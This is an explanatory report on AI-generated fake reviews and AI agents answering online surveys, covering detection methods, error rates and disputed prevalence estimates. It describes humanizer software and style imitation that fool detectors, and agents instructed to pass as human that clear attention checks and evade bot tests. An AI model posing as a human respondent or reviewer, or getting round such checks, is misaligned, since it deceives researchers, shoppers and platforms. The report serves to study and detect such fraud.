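Fakers can also pay for software that rewrites machine text to sound human, but software that fools one detector may have little effect on another. Jabarian and Imas put all their machine passages through one such "humanizer", StealthGPT. GPTZero then missed about two-thirds of the Amazon reviews, while Originality.ai missed 4% to 9% of them and Pangram missed 2.5% to 5%. Originality.ai did worse on restaurant reviews, missing up to 21%.

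Epoch AI tested imitation instead, with newer models. It gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by a known writer and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai had missed almost nothing written from a plain prompt, but they missed 10%, 11% and 18% of the imitations respectively, counting a "mixed" verdict as a miss. The miss rates were around a quarter for scientific writing and 4%, 6% and 19% for blog posts, which are probably the closest of the genres to reviews. The passages were about 500 words long, so imitations of 30-word reviews may be harder to catch. Anyone faking reviews can find genuine ones to imitate on every product page.

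In the same test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as machine-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. But all the human passages came from established bloggers, fiction authors and scientists. Someone writing in a second language may rely on common words and simple sentences, which a detector that measures predictability is more likely to flag. Neither Epoch AI nor Jabarian and Imas reported error rates by the writer's first language, so their low averages could hide a much higher rate for non-native writers.

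Better accuracy also won't fully protect non-native writers. If a customer has a chatbot correct a draft review, a detector may correctly flag the wording as machine-written, but the customer will still feel accused of lying. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions that want to allow this kind of help should set a strict limit on false positives and accept that more machine-written reviews will go undetected.

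### Accounts, devices and timing

Even a one-word review is linked to an account, a posting time and a product. Some detectors treat reviews, reviewers and products as points in a network, connect the ones that have something in common, and look for groups with suspiciously many connections.

*Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) looks for fake reviews on Amazon by examining which products share reviewers. Sellers who recruit from the same pool of paid reviewers share many of them, so their products form tight clusters. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers searched 65,000 home and kitchen products with 11 million reviews and flagged about 1,500 whose sellers had probably bought fake reviews. A seller can easily reword a review, but to stay out of a cluster it has to find reviewers whom other cheating sellers don't use.

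Newer systems analyse both the text of reviews and the links between them. *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called FraudSquad. It turns each review's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then links reviews by the same user, and reviews of the same product that have the same star rating or were posted in the same month. A neural network passes information along these links, so a review looks more suspicious if the reviews linked to it do.

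To test FraudSquad, Liu and colleagues had three language models write praise for 500 poorly rated or little-reviewed Amazon products and simulated posting it from hijacked accounts. FraudSquad found at least 96% of these fakes, and about nine in ten of the reviews it flagged were fake. On real Yelp reviews, it found 38% of those Yelp had filtered out, and only 34% of the reviews it flagged were among them. That is still better than chance, since Yelp had filtered about 13% of the reviews. Yelp's filter also makes mistakes, so it is an imperfect standard.

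The simulation probably made the fakes too easy to detect. Liu and colleagues had each hijacked account post two fakes, all within five days of a product's first real review, so FraudSquad could learn a pattern they had created. When engineers at JD.com, a large Chinese shopping site, tried FraudSquad on their own data, 69% of its flags were correct and it found 60% of the deceptive reviews.

*JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes those engineers' rival system for investigating suspicious reviews. Given a suspicious review, the system finds the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days, comparing pictures as well as text. It then looks up the users, devices and internet addresses behind them, and collects other reviews that came from the same sources at around the same time. A language model reads this evidence and writes a verdict with its reasons. The system acts automatically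 on clear cases and sends doubtful ones to a person.

The engineers assembled 300,000 reviews and tested the system on a subset of them. In that test, 98.8% of the reviews it flagged were deceptive, and it found 90.1% of the deceptive ones. The company's previous system scored 95.3% and 83.0% on these measures. In live use, the new system caught 27% more deceptive reviews and cut the time staff spent checking each case by three-quarters. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they established which of the 300,000 reviews were deceptive, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

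JD.com's language model had no special training for this job, and neither did the chatbots that Meng's team tested. The chatbots were given only a review and some product details, and they did no better than guessing. JD.com's model was also given records of who else used the same phone. When Lu and colleagues removed users, devices and internet addresses from the evidence, performance fell further than when they removed the related reviews. Outside researchers, regulators and shoppers can't copy the method because only the platform has those records.

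Fakers can adapt to network methods too, for instance by giving each fake account a believable history. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) tested detectors against simulated AI agents that invent a persona and write 10 to 20 plausible reviews of other products before praising the one they are promoting. The best detector that used text alone had an F1 score of 72%. The paper's own system, which combines text, links and timing, reached 83%. It benefits because campaigns tend to post in bursts, though a patient operator could spread the posts out.

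### How many flags are right?

Suppose a site has 10,000 reviews, 5% of them synthetic. Its detector catches 90% of the synthetic reviews and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones (its false positive rate).

- Of the 500 synthetic reviews, it flags 450.
- Of the 9,500 genuine reviews, it flags 190.

That makes 640 flags, of which 450, or 70%, are correct. If the site deletes every flagged review, about three in ten of the deleted reviews will be genuine. This happens even though the detector is as accurate as advertised, because genuine reviews outnumber synthetic ones 19 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

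This problem gets worse as synthetic reviews become rarer. If only 1% of the reviews were synthetic, the same detector would flag 90 synthetic reviews and 198 genuine ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged reviews would be genuine. Swarup and colleagues report false alarm rates below 4.5% against their AI agents. The lowest proportion of fake accounts they tested was five for every 1,000 genuine ones. At that proportion, a false alarm rate of even 1% would flag ten genuine users, while the detector could catch at most five fake accounts.

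Lowering the false positive rate to 0.5% would cut the number of people wrongly flagged on the site with 5% synthetic reviews from 190 to about 48, and 90% of the site's flags would be right. Even at 0.1%, a detector that ran on all of the more than 1.5 million new reviews JD.com receives each day would flag about 1,500 genuine ones daily. JD.com runs its full investigation only when something looks abnormal or a member of staff asks for it.

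### Estimating the synthetic share

An analyst who wants to know how common synthetic reviews are doesn't need to know which flags are right. The 640 flags amount to 6.4% of the reviews, which overstates the true share of 5%, but the analyst can correct for this. Flags come from synthetic reviews that the detector catches and from genuine reviews that it gets wrong. With ε as the synthetic share, as before,

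flag rate = ε × true positive rate + (1 − ε) × false positive rate

where the true positive rate is the share of synthetic reviews that the detector catches. Solving for ε gives

ε = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

and here that is (6.4% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when their test for it makes mistakes.

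The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it, especially the false positive rate. If that rate is really 1%, the same 640 flags imply a synthetic share of 6.1%. If it is 3%, they imply 3.9%. A true positive rate of 80% instead of 90% would move the estimate from 5% to 5.6%, so a ten-point error in that rate matters less than a one-point error in the false positive rate.

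When synthetic reviews are rare, the correction can produce an impossible estimate. If 1% of reviews are synthetic, the detector flags 2.88% of all reviews. An analyst who believes the false positive rate is 3% will then calculate a negative share of synthetic reviews.

Nobody knows the false positive rate for short reviews precisely. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a rate of 0.004% for English product reviews, based on the company's own tests. Jabarian and Imas found 0.5% for Pangram's detector on Amazon reviews, 125 times as high. Some of the difference comes from the cut-off. For each kind of text, they used the cut-off that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which for Pangram on Amazon reviews was only 0.008. With a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of their 1,992 human-written passages. Their 0.5% also comes from just one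 mistake in 200 reviews, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2.8%.

The rate also depends on who is writing. If a site has more non-native writers than the vendor's test data, and the detector flags them more often, the correction will count some of their reviews as machine-written. The site can reduce this risk by running the detector on its own reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since almost any flag on those would be a mistake. This assumes that its reviewers still write much as they did then.

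### Wording and sincerity

All these error rates are for identifying who or what wrote a review, not whether anyone holds the opinion in it. Liu and colleagues define spam as coordinated, repeated posting from fake or controlled accounts, so they do not count a review as spam just because a machine wrote it. Evidence about accounts can reveal such coordination, but it won't catch a shop owner's cousin who posts one favourable review from his own phone.

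Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would miss five-star Amazon reviews that people wrote themselves in exchange for refunds, and it would flag a customer's genuine complaint about a late parcel if a chatbot had helped write it.

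## How have language models changed online reviews?

Language model release dates are public, so researchers can check whether reviews as a whole change when a better model comes out, rather than judging reviews one at a time. Such a change might appear if people use the models to write reviews. Lerman and colleagues tried this on Trustpilot, using real reviews instead of generating their own.

### Before and after a new model

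The researchers obtained 13.8 million reviews of about 137,000 companies, all from 2023 and 2024. They listed ten dates on which OpenAI released a cheaper or more efficient model, cut the prices of its API (the paid service that lets developers' software use its models), or did both. They compared reviews from the seven days before each date with reviews from the seven days after, leaving out the date itself. These windows contain about 2.8 million reviews of 72,000 companies.

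Ratings can drift in any fortnight for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, so Lerman and colleagues needed a comparison group. They used verified reviews, much as the hotel study used Expedia's. Anything that moves both kinds of review equally drops out of the subtraction:

effect = (unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before)

Economists call this difference-in-differences. The full calculation also adjusts for each company's usual rating and for the calendar week. It gives each company's daily average the same weight, whether that average comes from one review or a hundred.

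After the ten dates, the average verified rating rose by 0.0045 stars, too little to distinguish from zero. The average unverified rating fell by 0.0126 stars, a drop of 0.017 relative to verified reviews. Also relative to verified reviews, the one-star share of unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the five-star share fell by 0.46.

These shifts are small. Unverified reviews already averaged about one star lower than verified ones before the events. If the shift applied equally to every review, it would mean about 1,900 extra one-star reviews among the roughly 560,000 unverified reviews posted in the ten weeks after the events. The drop was largest three to five days after an event and then faded. The gap between the two kinds of review had been steady in the week before, which supports the comparison.

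| | Average rating (stars) | One-star share (points) | Five-star share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten dates | −0.017* | +0.34* | −0.46* |
| New model only (four dates) | −0.032* | +0.70* | −0.86* |
| Price cut only (four dates) | −0.005 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Both (two dates) | −0.011 | +0.20 | −0.34 |
| Companies with 50–80 reviews | −0.035 | +0.60 | −1.17* |
| Companies with 80–152 reviews | −0.013 | +0.33 | −0.22 |
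| Companies with 152–431 reviews | +0.005 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Companies with 431 or more reviews | −0.022* | +0.33 | −0.77* |

(An asterisk marks an estimate that differs from zero at the usual 5% level. The company rows cover all ten dates.)

New models drove the result, and price cuts had no visible effect, probably because generating text costs fakers so little. At OpenAI's March 2023 price, a typical 33-word review cost roughly a hundredth of a cent to generate.

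Lerman and colleagues also conclude that the effect is concentrated among the companies with the fewest and the most reviews. Their estimates are too rough to support this firmly. The margins of error for companies with 50–80 reviews and those with 80–152 overlap heavily, and the comparison leaves out companies with fewer than 50 reviews.

### Did companies attack their rivals?

The researchers suggest that companies used the new models to post bad reviews of competitors. Such a review moves a high average further than fake praise does, and it doesn't reveal which company benefits. They add that a believable, detailed complaint may be harder to write than generic praise, so a better model would help more with complaints. These attacks are rarely profitable on Amazon, but an unverified Trustpilot review requires no purchase.

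It is plausible that rivals added one-star reviews, but the numbers don't fit that theory very well. If rivals had only added one-star reviews, the five-star share could not have fallen by more than the one-star share rose. For example, if 40 of 99 reviews are one-star and 50 are five-star, one more one-star review raises the one-star share by 0.6 points and lowers the five-star share by 0.5. On Trustpilot, the five-star share fell by more than the one-star share rose. The difference could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.1 points. But among the smallest and largest companies, too, the clear change is a loss of five-star reviews.

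There is also no good evidence that the number of one-star reviews went up. Unverified one-star reviews fell slightly relative to verified ones after the events, but the two counts had already been diverging, so Lerman and colleagues set the counts aside.

Trustpilot's filter might explain the missing praise, because the data contain only reviews that got past it. If fakers use each new model both to praise themselves and to attack rivals, and the filter catches more of the praise, outsiders would mainly see the attacks, even if most fakers were promoting themselves. Lerman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that a general change in filtering caused the whole effect, because such a change should have affected companies of every size. Their argument relies on the size pattern, which is shaky.

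Real customers might also have written some of the complaints. Someone who couldn't be bothered to complain about a late refund might do it once a chatbot offers to draft the text. This would explain why releases mattered and price cuts didn't. API prices matter to people who generate text in bulk, whereas OpenAI also put GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, released in May and July 2024, into the free version of ChatGPT. On the other hand, the older free model could already write a decent complaint, and a tool that makes complaining easier shouldn't stop working after a week. (Neither should a tool for sabotage.)

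The average length of reviews and their similarity to one another didn't change measurably, although Lerman and colleagues had expected AI to make reviews more similar. This is only weak evidence that AI had no effect, because a change in fewer than one review in a hundred would hardly move either average.

The comparison group, verified reviews, also has problems. Which?'s *Did travel companies pay their way to better ratings on Trustpilot* explains that reviews get the "verified" label when a company automatically invites all its customers to write one. But the Italian Competition Authority's *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice* (2026) found that Trustpilot's checks were inadequate even for reviews with that label, and that its services let companies choose whom to invite. Trustpilot told Reuters that it strongly disagreed and would appeal. If companies used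 new models to fake verified praise, the gap between verified and unverified reviews would widen even if no one attacked a rival.

Only four of the ten dates are releases alone, and an unrelated event in one of those weeks could distort the result. On 19 July 2024, the day after GPT-4o mini came out, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded thousands of flights. Verified reviews wouldn't fully cancel this out, because a stranded passenger is likely to complain without an invitation. July had the smallest average drop of the four releases, 0.012 stars, so the outage can't explain the overall result. But the standard errors treat thousands of companies as separate evidence even though they all went through the same four weeks. Running the same analysis on weeks with no OpenAI news would show how often a drop of 0.03 stars occurs anyway,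 but Lerman and colleagues report no such test.

The list of dates is debatable too. It includes the launch of a model that can't write text (it turns text into numbers for uses such as search) and leaves out the March 2023 release of GPT-4, which was a large improvement but not a cheap one.

Lerman and colleagues also found that bursts, days on which one company received 20 to 99 unverified reviews, were more common after new releases. The increase was roughly one burst for every 10,000 days of a company's reviews. They see this as a sign of automated posting, but they analysed one-star and five-star bursts only together, so the extra bursts could be praise. Most of the increase followed the release of 18 December 2024. The week after that release ended on Christmas Day, and late parcels at that time of year could easily bring a shop 20 complaints in a day.

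The study is decent evidence that unverified ratings dipped after several releases in 2024. It is much weaker evidence that fake reviewers caused the dip, and the idea that they were attacking rivals is still a guess.

The method also can't measure how common synthetic reviews are, because it subtracts the level before each event. A rise from 1% to 1.5% of unverified reviews would look the same as a rise from 10% to 10.5%. Lerman and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound on AI activity, which is right only if AI caused the shift.

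### What platforms remove

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million it received, according to its latest transparency report, from November 2026, as covered in NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) adds that software made 91% of the removals. Trustpilot's annual results, reproduced in DirectorsTalk Interviews' *Trustpilot delivers strong FY25 growth with expanding margins and AI momentum*, give the same total but credit all of it to the company's AI models.

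In 2024 Trustpilot removed 4.5 million of 61 million submitted reviews (the 61 million figure is from SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*). Over the next year, removals grew by 73% and submissions by 15%, which raised the share removed from 7.4% to 11%.

The jump could reflect more fakes, better detection, or both. Trustpilot warns that "bad actors" are using AI, but AJ Bell's *Trustpilot extends buyback after growth accelerates in second half* reports that the company also told investors it had introduced new AI-enabled fraud detection. Like any detector's flag rate, the share of reviews that a platform removes depends on both how many are fake and how many of those it catches.

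Trustpilot's published totals could reflect either better detection or a larger share of fake reviews. Suppose that 15% of submissions were fake in both years and that Trustpilot never removed a genuine one. If it caught half the fakes in 2024 and three-quarters in 2025, it would have removed 7.5% of submissions and then about 11%, and fewer fakes would have got through in the second year. If it caught the same proportion of fakes in both years, their share of submissions must have grown by half.

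Removal rates are even harder to compare between platforms. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a third party's count of deletions from Google Maps. The 1.95% figure can't include fakes that Google blocked before they appeared or deleted after the first week, so it doesn't mean that Google Maps has fewer fakes than Trustpilot. Reviews that named staff disappeared at 1.01 times the rate of other reviews, which suggests that Google barely enforced a rule about such reviews that it had introduced in April.

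Tripadvisor counts AI-generated reviews separately, and says it removed 214,000 of them in 2024, about 0.7% of all the reviews it received (Tripadvisor, 2025). That is well below the 360,000 reviews it linked to companies rewarding their own staff for positive reviews. Tripadvisor stopped 2.7 million fraudulent reviews that year, and 54% of the fraud was "boosting", in which people connected to a business praise it, according to Hospitality Net's *Tripadvisor's 2025 Transparency Report reveals strong review submissions and improved fraud detection*.

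Even those 214,000 reviews may mostly describe real stays. A Tripadvisor representative told CNBC that most AI-written reviews aren't fake and come from ordinary travellers who want to polish their writing, though the company has an interest in playing down fraud. Tripadvisor removes AI-written reviews anyway because it doesn't want the site to become "a sea of sameness".

### What polishing does to a review

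The sameness matters for software as well as for readers. Many sites use recommender systems, which predict what a customer will like, and some of these systems learn from the text of reviews. Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, tested what happens when a language model writes those reviews.

The researchers started with 56,593 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2002 to 2012, before chatbots could have written them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to produce two new versions of each. For the first, the model improved the traveller's original review and made it match the star rating. For the second, it wrote a review from scratch using only the ratings and facts about the hotel and the stay. The ratings stayed the same, so any difference in the results had to come from the words.

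The machine versions were more alike than the human originals. On a scale where 1 means the closest possible match in meaning, the average similarity between two reviews was 0.47 for the originals, 0.51 for the polished versions and 0.57 for those written from scratch. The originals contained about 193,000 different words, the polished versions 103,000 and those written from scratch 18,000, though some of the human total is probably misspellings. In a sample of 1,000 reviews, a classifier that labelled the main emotion in each found 22 emotions in the originals, 14 in the polished versions and 9 in those written from scratch. The machine versions were also slightly more positive.

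Ziv and colleagues then trained a recommender system on each set of reviews. In one test, the system predicted the rating a traveller would give a hotel, using the traveller's recent reviews and recent reviews of the hotel. In a second test, it ranked 100 hotels, one of which the traveller had given five stars. It scored 1 for ranking that hotel first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on, and 0 if the hotel ranked below tenth.

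| Text used in training | Typical rating error (stars) | Average ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.154 | 0.061 |
| Human reviews | 1.014 | 0.078 |
| Human reviews, polished by a model | 1.029 | 0.067 |
| Reviews written from ratings and hotel facts | 1.052 | 0.063 |

AI-polished reviews kept about nine-tenths of the reduction in rating error that human text brought, but only about a third of the improvement in ranking. So AI-assisted reviews can preserve a hotel's average rating while losing some information about how travellers' tastes differ. A company that reads reviews to learn why customers are unhappy may lose some of that detail too, though Ziv and colleagues didn't test this.

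Training on machine-written reviews increased the error. A system trained on human reviews did just as well when the researchers gave it machine-written reviews to work from, with an error of 1.011. A system trained on reviews that the model wrote from scratch had an error of 1.041 even when it was given human reviews. Asking the model for an enthusiastic, balanced or critical tone in the training reviews reduced the error from 1.052 to between 1.030 and 1.038, which was still higher than the error after training on human reviews.

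The study used one model's reviews of one kind of product, and these replaced every review in the training set. Real sites mix human and model-written reviews, and some of their ratings are also false. But the results give platforms a reason to keep their older human reviews for training and to record which newer ones a model helped write.

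## Are AI systems answering online surveys?

Many survey researchers get their respondents from survey panels, which are standing pools of people whom companies pay to take surveys, or from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. In November 2025, Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) tests of an AI agent that answers surveys on its own. Researchers have since argued about how many such agents are already taking surveys.

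### What the autonomous respondent could do

Westwood gave OpenAI's o4-mini model made-up personas, each with an age, income, education, party and home state. The system kept a record of its earlier answers, which helped it stay consistent. Personas with higher incomes reported paying more rent. Personas over 65 had children but spent no time at children's sports, because the children had grown up.

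The best-known result comes from 20 attention checks, questions that catch people who aren't reading, for instance by giving an instruction to follow. Westwood gave all 20 to the model under each of 300 personas, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon, and when a question told humans to type one number and language models to type another, it always typed the human's number. It also declined 98% of tasks that are easy for a chatbot but that most people can't do, such as writing code in Fortran, an old programming language. It was less convincing on state capitals because it got 75% right, more than Westwood would expect from a typical person.

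Westwood estimated that the system costs about $0.05 per survey to run, so someone using it on a survey that pays $1.50 would keep about 97% of the fee.

To save time, he had the model generate most of its answers directly instead of working through a live survey page, and he didn't enter it in a real panel. The tests are strong evidence that a model can write answers that pass the usual checks, but they didn't cover whether it could also open an account, get invitations and collect payment week after week.

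### How few fakes can reverse a poll

Westwood also looked at seven national polls, with an average of 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. He calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead.

Suppose candidate A leads B by 1 percentage point in a poll of 1,599 people. A then has about 16 more supporters than B. Every added response for B reduces the difference by one, so 17 fakes put B ahead, and they make up only about 1% of the enlarged sample. In general, B takes the lead once

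number of fakes > number of genuine respondents × A's lead

In a poll of average size, 10 fake responses would cancel a lead of about 0.6 percentage points, and 52 would cancel a lead of about 3.3 points.

Westwood found that 55 to 97 fake responses would have put the new leader ahead by more than the poll's margin of error. He seems to have used the margin for one candidate's share, which is about 2.5 points in a poll of this size. The margin for the gap between two candidates is nearly twice as wide, and exceeding it would take roughly 90 to 135 fake responses.

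Chance alone could easily reverse a 1-point lead, so a reversal caused by fake responses is less serious than it sounds. Fakes do more damage to an average of several polls, because averaging reduces chance errors but not a bias that the polls share. Westwood simulated ten polls of 1,500 people and added fewer than 30 fakes to each of five, making a narrow lead look like a statistical tie. Thirty fakes move one such poll by about 2 points, so adding them to half the polls moves the average by about 1.

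The calculation assumes that all the fake respondents back the same candidate. Someone who runs agents to collect survey fees has no reason to take sides, but the agents may lean one way anyway. Without any partisan instruction, Westwood's personas chose the Democratic candidate for president in 2028 by 56% to 38%. If voters were evenly split and such agents made up 5% of the sample, the poll would show a Democratic lead of 0.9 points.

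An attacker would also need panel accounts, and the panel would have to pick those accounts for the targeted poll. Westwood thinks polls that recruit people by random phone number or postal address are probably immune.

### The dispute in PNAS

Four Dutch researchers suspected from patterns in reaction times that bots had taken part in one of their experiments on Prolific's panel (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, letter in PNAS, 24 February 2026). Chetverikov reanalysed the data, compared them with results from a similar offline task, and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded (*Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, 2026).

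In a follow-up, *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's group conceded that their markers couldn't establish that bots were present. But they also presented videos of bots completing three typical behavioural tasks. They had made these bots just by prompting a model, which weakens another of Chetverikov's arguments, that building a bot for any one task would cost more than it could earn.

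Westwood and Frederick had meanwhile answered the first letter in PNAS with an audit of one platform, and described AI contamination as "real and substantial" in their title. According to *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), they looked for signs of AI in respondents' typing speed and pasting.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that this work mixes up three situations:

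- A person gets a chatbot's help with some answers.
- A person gives an agent a link to one survey, and the agent completes it.
- An agent operates inside a managed panel, taking survey after survey with no person involved.

They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey it has been given. Companies such as Prolific track each panel member's identity, devices and past behaviour, so an agent on the panel would need a believable account history as well as good answers.

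Fake accounts and real members who use AI agents require different remedies. Identity checks make it hard for one operator to run a thousand accounts, but they don't stop a verified member from having an agent answer a survey. Seventeen such members would be enough to reverse a 1-point lead in a poll if their agents all favored the trailing side.

Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code, which seems too harsh. In an October 2025 draft, Westwood wrote that he had posted the code for generating and analysing the responses and held back only the scripts that enter them into a live survey. Rothschild and colleagues' more serious complaint is that Westwood and Frederick's letter doesn't provide the questionnaire, the sampling method or the steps of the analysis, so nobody can tell whether the audit measured AI use or something else.

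PNAS rejected the Rothschild letter on 22 May 2026, and the group then posted it online. One of the authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company, which benefits when researchers trust its panel.

### How many people use a chatbot to answer?

Published figures for AI in surveys range from 0.01% to 84%, largely because researchers have counted different things on different platforms.

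In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin looked for people using chatbots to answer surveys. In July and August 2025, they paid 250 Americans to answer questions about drones and privacy. They suspected participants of using AI if they admitted it, if they both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or if they pasted something for every open-ended question. On the same five-minute survey, these criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. The study's acknowledgements name no funder.

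The Prolific figure represents four people. A longer version of the survey, also with 50 Prolific participants, had one suspected AI user, and a version that asked people not to use AI had none. The MTurk figure may not represent 41 independent people, because about two-fifths of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses. Some of those who said they used AI may have been clicking at random.

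Xu and Malkin found no agents, but browser agents weren't widely available that summer. When they tested three commercial ones in February 2026, Google's Gemini refused to complete any survey. Anthropic's Claude completed some, but refused in all 30 trials that included a request for human answers only. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 such trials. The agents usually identified themselves as AI when asked, unlike Westwood's system, which had instructions to pass as human.

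A much-repeated figure of 45% comes from a pilot study at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where that share of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers were obviously machine-written, but people also copy text to look up a word or save a draft. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports this result, but at one point makes the stronger claim that up to 45% of submissions were evidently shaped by a language model. The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), describes the 45% as copying and pasting.

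In their main study, Rilla and colleagues added bot checks and blocked pasting, and only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. Another 1.6% repeated a keyword from hidden text that only software could read. A few participants who passed every check still submitted identical nonsense.

Self-reported use is also high. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third of roughly 800 Prolific users said they had used language models in some of their survey work. This is compatible with 8% in a single survey, since people who have used a chatbot for a few surveys don't necessarily use one every time.

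### How many respondents are agents?

The first estimates came from survey companies. Morning Consult, a polling firm, had OpenAI's Operator agent complete a test survey 100 times, then searched its own data for the traces Operator had left in the test. In 2025, Martherus reported in *Are LLMs Taking Online Surveys?* that about 0.01% of a month's interviews showed signs of Operator. The search covered only that product.

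CloudResearch, which runs its own panel and also recruits through MTurk, later announced that it had detected autonomous agents on its platforms. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson wrote that they made up less than 0.1% of traffic and described a handful as impressive. Robinson withheld details of the method to avoid helping people who build such agents. That is understandable, but it means outsiders can't check the figure.

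Prolific funded the largest comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), and Gordon was its lead author. The researchers recruited 5,200 people in 13 samples from 10 platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 sources and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. (Retraction Watch calls the sources 13 companies, but there were only 10 platforms.)

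In a trial beforehand, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of 124 completed by people. The AI surveys came from only five agents, each run 25 times, so the trial doesn't show how often the tool would miss other agents. Westwood, who declined an invitation to work on the study, told Retraction Watch that nobody could verify its claims because Prolific hadn't given outside researchers access to the tool.

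The flagged responses showed low comprehension and inconsistent answers. When Gordon's team gave the same survey to three chatbots, the chatbots outperformed the human participants on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that most of the flagged responses came from the kind of scripted bots that had been a problem on MTurk for years. This conclusion is reasonable, but the results would look the same if the detection tool had missed capable AI agents.

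The best independent evidence dates from October 2026. Zhang and colleagues, who work at five universities, tried 12 AI tests on 211 people whom research assistants supervised in person. They kept the five tests that almost no supervised person failed and that commercial agents often did. Ordinary attention checks didn't make the list, because agents pass them too. The five included typing patterns and hidden instructions that only software would read. (Operator had ignored hidden instructions in Morning Consult's trial, so a test that catches one agent may miss another.)

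Anyone who failed at least one of the five checks counted as possible AI. This share was 2.4% among the supervised people. On the seven online platforms, it ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on MTurk, with 10.8% on CloudResearch's own panel and 19.6% on Qualtrics.

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk | Who ran or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People suspected of using a chatbot | 8% | 83.7% | University researchers, no funder named |
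| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Responses that Prolific's tool flagged as agents | At most 1% | 11–16% | Prolific |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five AI tests | 6.0% | 41.0% | University researchers |

The difference between each platform's rate and the supervised group's 2.4% may not all be due to AI. People at home can look up an answer or paste one from somewhere else, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this could make them fail. The supervised participants had little chance to do either because a research assistant was nearby. Prolific's rate also wasn't clearly higher than the supervised group's. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a PNAS commentary by Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), nevertheless treats the full 6% to 41% as the share of bots.

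Survey respondents who looked like bots have previously turned out to be people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Leib Litman of CloudResearch found groups of people abroad with poor English who answered surveys for money, and Facebook posts offering MTurk accounts for sale. Prolific's study also found that differences in the quality of human answers matter several times more than agents do. MTurk's numbers are now less relevant to anyone planning a new survey, because it stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026.

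Some well-designed agents might have evaded detection in all of these studies. Zhang and colleagues had six outside experts build agents without seeing the tests, and the tests detected every agent. Another agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey, was never detected. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. The researchers infer that few such agents are in use, since their owners would lose money.

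This is a good argument about people who want the survey fee, but it doesn't cover people who want to change the result. Reversing the least close of Westwood's seven polls would have taken 52 responses. At $6.23 each, those cost $324, plus whatever the attacker pays for accounts. A company that wants to outscore a rival in a published satisfaction survey might consider that cheap. Nobody has documented such an attack, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that agents are quickly getting cheaper to run.

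### How do model answers differ from human ones?

The effect of fake respondents on a survey depends on how they answer as well as how many there are. In an early test by Bisbee and colleagues in 2024, ChatGPT personas gave social and political groups average ratings close to those given by humans, but their ratings varied less than human ratings did. The same prompt also gave noticeably different results three months later.

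Later tests have mostly found the same lack of variety. Martherus reported that Operator named vanilla or chocolate as its favourite ice cream 96% of the time, and that three famous postcodes made up over 80% of the ones it gave as its own. The review *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) also concludes that model answers can vary less than human ones. Personas restore only some of the variety. Westwood's respondents, for example, never agreed with two of the statements on a questionnaire about wanting to see society in chaos.

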